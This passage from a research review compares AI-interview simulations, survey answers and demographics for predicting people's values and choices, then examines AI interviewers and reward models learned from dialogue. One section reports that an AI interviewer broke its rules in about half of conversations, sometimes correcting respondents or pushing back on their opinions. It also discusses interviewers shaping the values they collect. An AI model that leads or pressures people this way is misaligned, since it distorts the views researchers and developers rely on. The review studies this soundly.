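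An earlier test on 59 participants had a similar result. After dropping the 30 questions whose answers were easiest to retrieve, the interview simulations scored 9.5 points higher than the demographic ones, on a scale that divides accuracy by test-retest agreement. Also dropping the 30 questions whose answers were easiest to infer reduced the lead to 8.0 points. The researchers don't know what explains the remaining lead. The political information in the transcripts can't be the only reason, because the demographic descriptions already included ideology and party.

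### Facts about a life and moral attitudes

The overall tie hides large differences between kinds of question.

| Questions | Demographics | Interview | Survey answers | Both | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political attitudes and voting (67) | 62% | 67% | 69% | 71% | 78% |
| Social and moral attitudes (30) | 61% | 65% | 68% | 69% | 79% |
| Descriptions of oneself (18) | 45% | 66% | 62% | 68% | 76% |
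| Facts and behaviour (35) | 65% | 80% | 76% | 81% | 85% |

The interview predicted facts about people's lives and how they describe themselves, such as their health or social class, better than survey answers did, but survey answers were better for attitudes. On the social and moral questions, which are the closest to values as defined here, the interview closed only about a fifth of the gap in accuracy between demographics and the retest, while survey answers closed roughly two fifths. Adding the interview to the survey answers gained one more point.

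The American Voices script covers what happened to people and how they get by. It has no questions about abortion, sex or suicide, all of which the General Social Survey covers. Its one direct question about values, "What do you value the most in your life?", comes at the end, with a suggested limit of 80 seconds. Unsurprisingly, in the transcripts people stated only 1 per cent of their answers to the survey's social and moral questions and implied another 23 per cent. This is not enough to conclude that conversation is a poor source of moral views. An interviewer who spent two hours on moral questions might learn far more, but Park and colleagues didn't try this.

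The test also favoured surveys because the answers to be predicted came from the same questionnaire as the survey input and had the same format. A model that had to predict whether someone disapproves of sex before marriage could use her answer about sex between teenagers. When asked to look for such clues, Claude found that a person's other survey answers stated or implied 55 per cent of the answers to be predicted, compared with 41 per cent for the interview transcripts.

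Interviews had a similar advantage on facts. The interview script and the General Social Survey both cover work, family and religion, and dropping near-identical questions doesn't remove that overlap. For example, the interviewer asked people which party they supported. The researchers didn't score the model on that question, but the model could still use the answer to predict others. Interviews and surveys therefore both look more predictive here than they would on an unrelated subject.

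All participants were interviewed before they took the survey, and two hours of talking about race, politics and money may have affected their answers. The study has no group that took the survey without the interview, so it can't rule this out.

### The same records with trained models

In the comparison so far, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted answers from a prompt, without having seen anyone else's answers to the questions. How much information is usable depends on the model, so Park and colleagues also trained models on some participants and tested them on others.

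They began with gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard statistical method that learns which combinations of answers go together. Given survey answers and demographics, the trees predicted 72.6 per cent of the answers correctly, 3.3 points more than Claude did from survey answers. The surveys therefore contained more information than Claude extracted from them. But the trees had to be trained on other people's answers to the exact question being predicted. With answers from 200 people, they reached 69.8 per cent, about the same as the interview simulations.

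Transcripts gave the opposite result. To use them with the same method, the researchers converted each one into a list of numbers representing the meaning of its text. The method could use almost none of the information in the transcripts. Its accuracy was 61.6 per cent, no better than the 62.1 per cent from demographics, although Claude scored 69.4 per cent when it read the same conversations.

The most accurate model, at 75.2 per cent, was Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller language model with public weights. The researchers trained it on interviews, survey answers and participants' responses to the target questions. The same training with only demographics gave 62.2 per cent, so the improvement came almost entirely from the interviews and survey answers. The researchers used these two sources together, so the result doesn't show which would improve a trained model's accuracy more.

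### Distortions in simulated groups

A developer may want to simulate a whole population, but predicting individuals well doesn't guarantee a realistic group. For instance, if a model always picks each person's most likely answer, unusual answers become too rare. Park and colleagues compared the simulated sample with the real one on eight measures.

| Measure | Demographics | Interview and survey | Participants | Gap closed |
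|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average answers, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Spread of answers, relative to participants' | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Options an answer must move, on average, to match the real distribution | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Strength of correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Share of all variation along one dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% | 64% |
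| Strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to real ones | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Excess of self-interested choices in the games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | none |

Using both records closed a median of 53.5 per cent of the gap. The interview alone closed 42 per cent and the survey alone 40 per cent, so the two performed similarly on this test too. The trained Qwen model closed 69 per cent.

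The remaining errors are large enough to matter. Real people hold untidy mixtures of views, and simulated people are too consistent. If a developer used them to look for compromises between liberals and conservatives, the two sides would appear further apart than they are. The inflated experimental effects would mislead somebody planning a study. In four of the five experiments, the effects from the interview simulations implied that 3 to 20 people per group would be enough, when the real effects called for 21 to 145. (One of these experiments had a single group, so its figures are totals.)

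Accuracy also varied between groups of people. When predictions were based on demographics, accuracy differed by 7.9 points between the best-predicted and worst-predicted ideological groups. The gap was 4.5 points with survey answers and 6.9 with interviews, which is not clearly different from 7.9. Between racial groups, the gap was 1.8 points with demographics and 3.6 with interviews. The consistency of people's own answers over two weeks differed by about as much between racial groups, so some groups were harder to predict with any method.

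### Choices with money at stake

The five games test whether what people say about themselves predicts how they treat others when treating them well costs money. In the dictator game, a player divides five dollars between herself and a stranger. In the trust game, one player can send up to three dollars to another, the amount triples, and the second player decides how much to return. Park and colleagues count the two roles as separate games. The other two are a public goods game, in which four people decide how much to pay into a shared pot, and a prisoner's dilemma. Participants knew that one game, chosen at random, would determine their bonus.

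Neither interviews nor surveys gave better predictions than demographics. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics, 0.28 with the interview, and 0.29 with either survey answers alone or the interview and survey answers together. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21.

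The simulated players were less trusting and less generous than the real ones. In the trust game, participants sent 68 per cent of their money, while the simulations with both records sent 52 per cent. Participants paid 74 per cent into the shared pot, and the same simulations paid 56 per cent. A model with no information about anyone chose 50 per cent in both games, so the personal records barely changed its default choices. The records improved accuracy more in the prisoner's dilemma, where participants cooperated 64 per cent of the time, the demographic simulations 98 per cent, and the simulations with both records 70 per cent.

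The researchers also tested how well the model predicted who would give more than others within each game. The correlation was 0.11 when the model was given the interview and 0.04 when it was given demographics, so the transcripts contained some relevant information, but very little. A person's choice in the same game two weeks earlier was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.44. This supports Russell's view that behaviour is the best evidence of preferences, at least when the past and new choices are of the same kind.

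The simpler explanation for this result is that the interviews may have contained too little relevant information. The script has no question about how someone would share money with a stranger, and when Claude searched the transcripts for any basis for a prediction, it found one in only 5.5 per cent of cases. The result could also mean that people don't live by the values they state. Park and colleagues suggest something close to this, that interviews may capture how people see themselves but not how they respond to particular incentives. How people share a few dollars in an anonymous game may also be a poor guide to their generosity elsewhere. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to interview people about fairness and trust, then watch them play.

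### The headline of 85 per cent

Many readers know this study for a different figure, the 85 per cent accuracy on the General Social Survey that the researchers reported for their interview simulations in 2024. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that this figure is the simulations' accuracy divided by the participants' own test-retest agreement.

Normalised accuracy allows for people's own inconsistency, but it makes weak predictions look strong. On the current figures, always guessing the most common answer scores about 75 per cent when normalised, and predicting from demographics scores 77 per cent. The interview scores 88 per cent, and the interview and survey records together score 92 per cent. On the same data, the interview's raw accuracy is 69.4 per cent.

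The new results differ from the old headline result because of two other changes. First, the scoring now excludes survey questions that the interviewer also asked, which the researchers had originally planned to include. On the remaining 150 questions, GPT-4o predicts 65.6 per cent of answers correctly from the interview, or 83 per cent when normalised. Second, switching from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 added almost four points of raw accuracy. It added about as much to predictions from demographics, so the interview's advantage stayed at around nine points.

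Several of the researchers have a financial interest in the method. Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, and Robb Willer owns shares in it. Jonne Kamphorst co-founded another simulation company, Prior Foundry. According to their disclosure, they designed the study, collected the data and ran the first analyses before either company existed, but made the revisions afterwards. They have published their code and let academic researchers apply for the survey answers. They haven't released the transcripts, which are hard to anonymise, so outsiders can't check the interview results.

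### Simulations tested on new topics

Peng and colleagues reached a much less favourable result. They started from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which more than 2,000 Americans answered over 500 questions. Its creators had reported that simulations built from these answers were 72 per cent accurate on questions held back from the model, or 88 per cent when normalised, but they hadn't compared this with the accuracy achieved using demographics alone.

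To test whether the simulations worked on unfamiliar material, Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new preregistered studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms, willingness to share a news article and interest in a particular job.

| What the model read | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 survey answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
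| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses. If a person chooses 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicts 6, the score is 0.83. By this measure, the model predicted no better with 500 answers than with 14 demographic facts. The correlations show that the answers did help the model tell people apart, but only slightly.

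Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers calculate correlations. For personality and the games, Park and colleagues take one person at a time and check whether the model predicted which of that person's scores would be high. A model can do well at this by predicting what is true of most people, for example that they are more agreeable than neurotic. Peng and colleagues take one question at a time and check whether the model predicted who would score higher than others. For the five games, the simulations based on demographics have a correlation of 0.56 by the first method and 0.04 by the second. For personality traits, the correlation for the simulations based on interviews drops from 0.83 to 0.56.

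Still, 0.56 is far above 0.20, so there must be other reasons. The most plausible is the difference between what the model read and what it had to predict. More than half of the Twin-2K-500 questions come from personality tests, and most of the others measure reasoning ability, economic preferences and common biases. The answers give little information about a person's views on hiring algorithms. The survey simulations in the other study predicted one General Social Survey question from the rest of the same survey. When they had to predict behaviour in the games, which was unlike anything they had read, their correlation across people was 0.10.

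The baselines also differed. Peng and colleagues included income, employment, religion and marital status among their demographic facts, so the other answers had less to add. The choice of language model probably matters less, because even GPT-4o gained almost nine points on the General Social Survey when given survey answers.

Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, also found that survey answers helped. They simulated people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain, using about 175 answers per person from a European survey on health, work, family and money, and then asked the simulations about saving for retirement. Simulations based on only seven demographic facts gave answers too close to the average and got too many financial questions right. Those with survey answers varied more and made more of the mistakes that real people make.

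Garzón and colleagues also repeated an older American study of how financial knowledge, tolerance of risk and thinking about the future combine to affect saving. Only simulations given survey answers reproduced the combined effects, though some of these effects had the wrong size or direction. Kamphorst and Bernstein also worked on this project, so it is not an independent confirmation.

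## Experiments that vary how the interview is conducted

The AI interviewer that Park and colleagues built based its follow-up questions on the script, the participant's answers and a running summary of the conversation. Everyone in the study had this kind of interview, so the results can't show whether the follow-ups drew out more useful information than a fixed list of questions would have. To find out what conversation adds, researchers have to keep the topic and the medium the same and vary only the interviewer.

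In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied how interviews were conducted. The interviews were about replacing a home's windows and doors, a subject far from ethics.

### The same topics with and without follow-ups

The participants were homeowners with household incomes of at least $75,000. The researchers randomly assigned them to an AI interviewer (139 people) or a static interview (154 people). Both groups used the same platform and spoke their answers aloud. The static group answered fixed questions on four topics. One question asked them to describe everything from first noticing that they needed new windows to making their choice, and listed the points to cover. The AI interviewer, which ran on GPT-5.1, aimed to cover nearly the same points and decided after each answer whether to ask more or move on.

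A third group, of 24 people, talked to professional interviewers. The researchers added this group later and recruited it separately, so the comparison with human interviewers isn't randomised. People had to book an appointment, and an unexpectedly large number didn't turn up, so those who did may have been unusually willing to talk.

| | AI interviewer | Static | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
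| Minutes the participant spoke | 8.1 | 4.3 | 11.3 |
| Words the participant spoke | 952 | 609 | 1,404 |
| Times the participant spoke | 30.5 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| Themes covered: the purchase (of 9) | 7.3 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Themes covered: knowledge of the brand (of 4) | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Themes covered: opinion of the brand (of 6) | 5.9 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Depth of answers about the purchase (0–4) | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
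| Energy in the participant's voice (0–1) | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Different customer needs found in 24 interviews | 112 | 76 | 109 |

Sessions took about half an hour, but this included other tasks, so the conversations were much shorter than the two-hour interviews discussed earlier.

GPT-4o counted the themes and rated how fully people developed each one. The answer "Cost and quality would be the two main things" scored 1 for depth, while an answer that discussed the company's reputation, the warranty and the need to withstand hurricane winds scored 4. The AI interviews covered more themes than static interviews on three of the four topics, all but a short opening topic on which the AI interviewer had only three turns. They went deeper on two topics. The AI interviews still covered more themes when the researchers compared answers with the same number of words, so length doesn't fully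 explain the difference.

However, the list of themes came from the interviewers' goals, so this measure favors an AI interviewer that works through its goals one by one over a human who drops one to pursue something unexpected.

People sounded more positive, energetic and assertive with a human interviewer, according to a model that estimates emotion from speech. The AI and static groups sounded alike on these measures and enjoyed the study equally. People talking to the AI interviewer paused more than the others, possibly because they were thinking or found the exchange awkward.

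The window company mainly wanted to know its customers' needs, meaning the benefits they were looking for. A language model extracted these from the transcripts, and an algorithm merged similar ones into a list of 252. For the same number of interviews, AI and human interviewers found about the same number of needs, and static interviews found a third fewer. For the same budget, AI interviews found 238 needs, static interviews 188 and human interviews 109, because the money paid for far fewer human interviews. The algorithm missed some duplicates, such as "Cost-efficient window and door replacements" and "Desire for a cost-effective solution for window replacement", so some of the higher counts may come from people talking longer and wording the same wish in more ways.

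### Predictions from the two formats

Deng and colleagues then simulated each participant in the AI and static groups to predict how that person had responded to material that hadn't come up in the interviews: two mail advertisements, two video commercials and two sets of three marketing claims. Participants had rated the advertisements on scales from 1 to 5, ranked the claims and explained their reactions. One version of each simulation used only demographics. The full version added both the transcript and the person's answers to questions about traits such as price-consciousness, so any improvement can't be attributed to the transcript alone.

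| Group and data | Rating accuracy | Pairs of claims in the right order | Similarity of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, demographics | 0.726 | 63% | 0.734 |
| Static, full | 0.742 | 67% | 0.758 |
| AI interviewer, demographics | 0.731 | 66% | 0.723 |
| AI interviewer, full | 0.743 | 67% | 0.744 |

A rating accuracy of 0.74 means the simulation missed by about one point on the five-point scale. Guessing would get half of the pairs of claims right.

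The full simulations were equally accurate in the two groups, so the extra 340 words that follow-ups drew out did not measurably improve accuracy. Deng and colleagues conclude that interviews improve on demographics, but the improvement was small. It was statistically clear on all three measures in the static group, but only for the similarity of the explanations in the AI group.

The study could easily have missed a modest difference between the formats. A rough calculation from the reported effect sizes suggests that follow-ups could have nearly doubled the gain in rating accuracy, or cancelled it, without the test detecting the change. Participants also judged each item only once, so the study could not measure test-retest agreement, which would have shown how accurate a simulation could be.

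### Two sources of error

Deng and colleagues used the explanations people had given to look for the causes of the simulation's errors. One cause was missing information, since what someone liked about a commercial was often unrelated to what they had said about buying windows. The other was that the simulation reasoned differently from the person, even when the transcript contained the relevant information.

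A language model scored each case from 0 to 4 for how much of the person's explanation could be traced to the interview, and for how closely the simulation's reasoning matched the person's. Predicted ratings were about a third of a point closer to the person's actual rating for each extra point for matching reasoning, and about a tenth of a point closer for each extra point for traceability to the interview. These are correlations, and the first is partly circular, because a simulation that predicts that someone will dislike a commercial will also tend to give reasons for disliking it.

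The simulations' explanations were also more analytical than people's. On a scale from 0 (gut reaction) to 4 (deliberate analysis), people's explanations of the mail advertisements averaged 1.3 and the simulations' averaged 2.2. The gap was much smaller for the marketing claims, where people averaged 2.5 and the simulations 2.7. This difference in style explained only a modest part of the mismatch in reasoning.

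The researchers then also gave each simulation in the AI group the person's response to a similar item. For example, when predicting a person's rating of one commercial, the model could read what that person had said about the other. Rating accuracy rose from 0.743 to 0.787, a gain almost four times as large as the one from adding the transcript and trait questions to demographics. The share of claim pairs in the right order rose only from 67 to 69 per cent, and the difference wasn't statistically clear.

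A likely reason is that the extra response showed how generous the person was with ratings. This helps predict whether they will give the next commercial a 2 or a 4, but not which of three claims they will put first. Even when the model was given the person's own explanation of the ranking it had to predict, it ordered only 81 per cent of pairs correctly.

### From home improvement to values

People who say what they think of a window commercial are mostly reporting a first impression. Ranking the claims was closer to a preference rating, because people read short texts, compared them and gave considered reasons. Follow-ups made no difference to final accuracy on that task either.

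Follow-ups may still matter more for values than they did in this study, where they mostly drew out further detail on points that the static question had already listed. A fixed question can't list the exceptions to someone's principle, because those depend on the principle. The woman with the hospital story mentioned her exceptions only when the interviewer asked further questions. A simulation without those exceptions would probably predict her judgement wrongly in the cases where they apply. But no experiment here tested this, and a good static form could ask everyone about exceptions.

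A similar item should also help with values when people rate replies on a scale, since some raters are more generous than others on any subject. But most preference ratings are comparisons, which a rater's general generosity doesn't affect, so the weak result for rankings is more relevant. Sorensen and colleagues did find that past ratings were the most useful data about a rater, though they gave the model several ratings rather than one.

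### How well AI interviewers do

Comparing static interviews with AI-led ones is fair only if the AI interviewer is competent. *Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) tested this using interviews on subjects such as climate change, career choice and trust in government. Either an AI or a person who had, or was completing, a doctorate conducted each interview. Eight doctoral students in sociology then graded the transcripts from 1 to 5 against what they thought an expert could have achieved, with 3 for an average expert.

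| Interview | Grade against an expert using text chat | Grade against an expert in person |
|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Human, text chat | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| AI, text chat | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| AI, voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |

Each average comes from only 15 to 17 grades, with a standard error of about 0.3, so the scores of the AI voice interviewer and the face-to-face human interviewers are too close to tell apart. The medium seems to matter at least as much as who asks the questions, since human interviewers did much worse when they had to type. The graders read only transcripts, so they could not judge warmth or tone.

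In a randomised experiment, Geiecke and Jaravel asked 466 Americans what made their lives meaningful. Some talked to an AI interviewer by text, and the rest typed answers into text boxes. The interviewed group wrote 460 words on average and the other group 190. Two sociologists compared 20 pairs of responses, matched by their rank in length within each group, and found the interview more informative in 75 per cent of their judgements and the text boxes in 2.5 per cent. The interviews also produced answers that a survey designer might not have thought to offer. Caring for a pet came up as a major source of meaning in 17 per cent of interviews, as often as religion.

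This experiment compared conversation with writing in text boxes, so it doesn't separate the effect of well-chosen follow-ups from that of simply being asked for more. Geiecke and Jaravel cite a study by Cuevas and colleagues that comes closer to separating these effects. It compared an AI interviewer that adapted its follow-ups to people's answers with one that asked the same follow-ups whatever people said. Participants were more satisfied with the adaptive interviewer, but their answers were no richer on several measures.

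AI interviews have a stronger record of finding ideas that researchers can then count with a survey. For *Conducting Qualitative Interviews with AI*, Chopra and Haaland (2023) ran 381 AI interviews with people who owned no shares. Many of them believed that investing meant studying companies and picking winners. A separate large survey then confirmed that shareholders and non-shareholders differed in this belief.

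In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 571 people in Germany about migration, by voice or text, and then gave them a full set of survey questions. Groups with similar survey scores thought about migration in markedly different ways. People who finished rated the interview at least as highly as the survey, but those ratings leave out people who gave up, and the share who finished depended on the format.

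Direct comparisons of AI and human interviewers provide limited evidence. An earlier study by Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues (2024) covered only 11 interviews. According to Deng and colleagues, the answers were of similar quality, but participants found the AI interview less interesting and less satisfying. *Can AI interview?* (2026) still describes the lack of systematic comparisons as a critical gap, and its own randomised experiment has 41 participants.

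Results for one AI interviewer may not hold for another. When Wuttke and colleagues tried replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 under the same instructions, the interviewer lost focus and asked too many follow-up questions, so they went back to GPT-4o.

### Leading questions and the wish to please

An interviewer can influence answers by suggesting them. Asking the woman with the hospital story "Was it the dishonesty that hurt?" suggests a value that she might not have named herself. Geiecke and Jaravel therefore instruct their AI interviewer never to suggest possible answers, "not even a broad theme". This rule makes it harder to study the limits of people's values. To learn whether someone's commitment to frankness has limits, an interviewer may have to raise a case she hasn't thought of, and the choice of case directs her attention.

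Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, checked how well an AI interviewer followed its rules. The interviewer broke at least one rule in about half of the conversations. Nearly all of those conversations contained a question that asked two things at once, and only a little over 60 per cent of people answered both parts. More serious faults were rarer. The interviewer corrected the respondent in about 6 per cent of conversations and pushed back against an opinion in about 5 per cent. These two figures may be too high, because many of the flagged cases were just requests for an example. However, a language model did the checking and may miss subtly leading questions. One of the researchers also works for CloudResearch, which makes the interviewing platform.

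People may also say what they think the interviewer wants to hear. An AI interviewer might reduce this problem if people don't expect it to judge them. In the study of meaning in life, 43 per cent said they would rather have an AI interviewer next time, 19 per cent preferred a human and the rest didn't mind. Some said they could be more honest without feeling judged. Chopra and Haaland report that most of their participants strictly preferred the AI. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, describes early signs that people are comfortable with them, particularly on sensitive topics, but calls for more research.

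Feeling comfortable is only indirect evidence of candour. A direct test would randomly assign people to a human or an AI interviewer and compare what they admit to. Participants' wish to please can also affect how they rate the interviews. In Geiecke and Jaravel's study, the AI interviewer itself asked participants to score how well the conversation captured their views. The average score was 3.58 out of 4, compared with 3.45 for people who judged their own text, and politeness could explain a gap that small.

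### Whether conversation reveals values or forms them

Even a neutral interviewer makes people think, and they may leave with a view they didn't have before. Austin and colleagues draw on the political scientist John Zaller's theory that people answer survey questions from whatever considerations come to mind most easily. After ten minutes discussing the hospital's lie, the participant has the harm of lying fresh in her mind. If the interviewer had asked about a time when a comforting falsehood helped someone, she might have ended up more tolerant of lying. On this view, a transcript partly reflects which topics happened to come up, and a model trained on it would learn values that the interviewer helped to form.

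Others reply that many people have no settled view for a quick question to find. Few have considered, for example, how a chatbot should talk to the bereaved. If someone ticks "agree" after four seconds, her answer also depends on what came to mind, and she has had less chance to notice what it commits her to. Wuttke and colleagues point out that fixed answer options in surveys can also introduce ways of seeing an issue that the respondent had never considered. Those who take this side would trust the view a person reaches after thinking about reasons and hard cases, even if she formed it on the spot.

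Austin and colleagues measured how much a short conversation changes people's answers. In December 2024, they asked 2,243 Americans whether undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay legally and whether higher tariffs would be good for the country, both on seven-point scales. They randomly assigned people to five groups:

- one answered the two questions and nothing more
- one also explained each answer in a text box
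- one answered and then discussed each answer with an AI interviewer
- one had the discussion first and then answered
- one had only the discussion

Everyone answered the two questions at the end of the survey, which for most groups was the second time.

Discussing an answer made people more likely to change it. The share who gave a different answer the second time was 13 percentage points higher for immigration and 8 points higher for tariffs than in the group that only answered the questions. Explaining the answer in a text box raised the share by 6 points for immigration and 3 points for tariffs, though the increase for tariffs could be chance. Giving a reason may therefore be enough to lead some people to change their answer, and the follow-ups led more people to do so.

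When people changed their answers after the AI discussion, they tended to move towards the extremes. Most people didn't change, though, and the average shift was only about 0.05 points on a scale where each answer can lie up to three points from the middle. People who had the discussion first supported letting immigrants stay by 0.35 points more than the other groups did, but their views on tariffs didn't differ. The question they answered also had a different introduction, which invited them to sum up now that they had thought the issue through, so the wording may have contributed to the difference.

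The order also affected the reasons people gave. Supporters of tariffs were more likely to mention domestic production if they answered the question before the discussion, and more likely to mention protecting jobs if the discussion came first. A developer turning such conversations into written principles could therefore get different principles from the same population, depending on the order.

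These were familiar political issues, and the interviewer was limited to three follow-up questions on each, though it sometimes asked more. A longer conversation about something people have never considered might change their views more. The instructions also told the interviewer to find out whether people were open to counter-arguments, which invites them to reconsider. An interview that only asked about experiences might have less effect.

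Deng and colleagues' data contain another hint that interviews affect later answers. The simulations based only on demographics matched people's explanations of the advertisements slightly less well in the AI group than in the static group. Those simulations used no transcripts and the groups were randomised, so unless the difference is due to chance, it must come from how the participants explained themselves after the interview.

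Some results suggest that conversation helps people work out what they think. In Geiecke and Jaravel's experiment, 52 per cent of the interviewed group said they could clearly identify what gave their lives meaning, compared with 41 per cent of those who typed answers into boxes, although people would also feel clearer if they had just talked themselves into an answer. Chopra and Haaland found that what people said in interviews predicted their economic behaviour half a year later, which would be unlikely if the interviews had produced only passing opinions. But beliefs about shares, the subject of these interviews, may be more settled than beliefs about chatbots, and an interview can itself change how people later behave.

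Austin and colleagues repeated their questions within minutes, so their experiment can't show whether the new answers lasted. A stronger test would give comparable groups different follow-ups and ask for their views again some weeks later. One group might discuss a lie that did harm, and the other a lie that spared someone pain. If both later give similar answers about the bereaved daughter, and give them more consistently than people who were never interviewed, they have probably reached a view of their own through reflection. If the groups still differ, the interviewer's choice of examples has shaped the values a developer would collect.

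## Experiments that train reward models from dialogue or from labels

Developers can also build reward models from interviews instead of labels. A label can be a preference rating or a verdict on a single case, such as good or bad. With dialogue, a person explains her standards and a language model applies them to cases she never saw. The conversations in these experiments lasted between 5 and 18 minutes on average, much shorter than the interviews discussed so far. Researchers can therefore compare which method gives a more accurate reward model for the same amount of a person's time.

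### Letting a language model ask the questions

Generative active task elicitation (GATE) was an early system in which a language model leads the questioning. The preprint *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* introduced it in 2023, and Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) published the final version under the same title. They begin with existing methods, including ordinary labelling, in which people judge whatever examples they are given, and active learning, in which an algorithm picks each new example based on what information is still missing. People who write prompts can use their own words, but they aren't asked any questions. GATE lets people answer in their own words, and the language model writes each new question based on the exchange so far.

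Li and colleagues tried three kinds of question. In one version the model asked open questions, such as which hobbies someone enjoyed and why. In another it asked only yes-or-no questions, and in the last it made up examples for the person to label. They had also tried an unrestricted conversation, but the model repeated itself or strayed from the task.

The 388 participants each spent up to five minutes on one method and one subject: which articles they liked to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what makes an email address valid. Participants then judged a set of test cases, including 28 situations in which somebody wants to steal bread. GPT-4 read each person's exchange and estimated the probability that they would say yes to each case. A method's score was the rise in the probability GPT-4 gave to the participant's real answers, added up over the five minutes, so a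 method that raised it by 10 points in the first minute would score higher than one that took all five minutes to do so.

For articles, open questions did better than labels, whether the examples were picked by an algorithm or at random, and better than a paragraph that people wrote about their own tastes. For email addresses, open questions again did better than the written paragraph, but only the made-up examples were clearly better than asking nothing. For stealing bread, open questions and the written paragraph did about equally well. Li and colleagues had no ready-made pool of examples for bread or email, so stealing bread, the only moral subject, has no ordinary labelling group. Each combination of method and subject had only 20 to 30 people.

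Participants generally found answering the model less demanding than writing a paragraph, especially when they only had to label examples or say yes or no. The model's questions also don't seem to have pushed people in one direction, since about the same share approved of each test case after either method.

### From a conversation to a reward model

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built reward models from dialogues using a system called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, and compared them with models trained on the same people's labels. In their first study, participants watched an agent move around a grid of 36 squares divided into four orchards, each with an owner. The agent earned rewards for picking apples, and some squares contained rubbish. Participants had to teach the system what it means for the agent to behave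 respectfully.

1. **Varied examples.** The system starts with more than 1,000 recordings of the agent. It converts them into numbers, sorts similar ones into groups and picks the most typical recording from each group.
2. **Critique.** The participant watches these recordings and explains in one to three sentences whether the agent was respectful in each.
3. **Hypothesis.** A language model reads the explanations and guesses the participant's criteria. For example, it may write that she seems to care whether the agent stays in its own orchard. It also suggests criteria she hasn't mentioned, such as whether the agent takes other people's apples.
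4. **Reflection.** The participant says whether the guess is right and whether the other criteria matter to her. If she has changed her mind, she can go back and explain the recordings again.
5. **Uncertain cases.** The language model predicts her verdict on a second set of recordings. The system shows her the one it is least sure about and asks her to explain it.
6. **Judging new cases.** The language model receives the whole dialogue and a text description of a new recording, and decides whether she would call the agent respectful.

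The system measures its uncertainty about a recording τ from the probabilities that the language model gives to the two verdicts:

$$U(\tau) = 1 - \left|\,p(\text{respectful} \mid \tau) - p(\text{disrespectful} \mid \tau)\,\right|$$

The uncertainty is 0.02 if the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, but 0.90 if they are 0.55 and 0.45, so a sentence from the participant about that recording is likely to help more. The full design repeats this step until no recording is too uncertain, but each person in the studies did it only once.

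The researchers personalize the reward model by putting the participant's dialogue in the language model's prompt, without retraining the language model. Participants explained four recordings in the first study and six cases in the second. After the dialogue, they labelled 50 further cases. The researchers used 30 of these to train small neural networks and the other 20 to test every method.

### Respectful agents and driving dilemmas

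The second study used the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must either stay on course or swerve, and each choice kills different people or animals. Participants chose what the car should do.

| What the reward model learned from | Respect (21 people) | Driving (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Dialogue without reflection | 59% | 53% |
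| 30 labels from the same person | 59% | 79% |
| 30 labels from each person, pooled | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect are balanced accuracies, which average a model's accuracy on the cases the person called respectful and its accuracy on those she called disrespectful. The researchers used this measure because a model could otherwise have scored well by always giving the verdict that was much more common. Guessing would score 50 per cent in both studies.

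A model given one short dialogue did better on respect than a network trained on 30 labels. Participants' explanations show why labels were a poor guide. Blair and colleagues found 12 different criteria in the dialogues. One participant cared only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven criteria each. Only one pair of participants used the same set. Some accepted the agent entering a neighbour's orchard if the neighbour had entered the agent's orchard first. Others wanted the agent to pick up rubbish before taking apples. A network trained on labels has to infer such rules from a list of verdicts, even though a participant can state each one in a sentence.

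Reflection appears to have added 9 points on respect (95 per cent interval 5 to 13) and 12 points on driving (4 to 27). But everyone completed the full dialogue, including the reflection, and the researchers then withheld part of it from the language model. The earlier version of the paper, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), describes the comparison model as using only what people wrote before they reflected. In the 2025 version, it also uses examples picked for their uncertainty. On either description, the full model had more text to work with.

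The order of the tasks also favoured reflection, because people labelled the test cases after the dialogue. Five of the 21 said that the system's suggestions had led them to reconsider what respect meant, so their labels followed a standard that appeared in the full dialogue but not in their first explanations. Part of the 9 points may therefore come from the system predicting values it had helped to form.

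### Accuracy per minute

Participants needed an average of 15 minutes and 57 seconds for the dialogue about respect, and 13 minutes and 37 seconds to label 50 recordings. At that pace, the 30 labels used for training took a little over 8 minutes. For the driving dilemmas, the dialogue took 18 minutes and 28 seconds, and 30 labels took about 7 minutes.

| | Minutes | Accuracy | Points above guessing, per minute |
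|---|---|---|---|
| Respect, dialogue | 16.0 | 68% | 1.1 |
| Respect, 30 labels | 8.2 | 59% | 1.1 |
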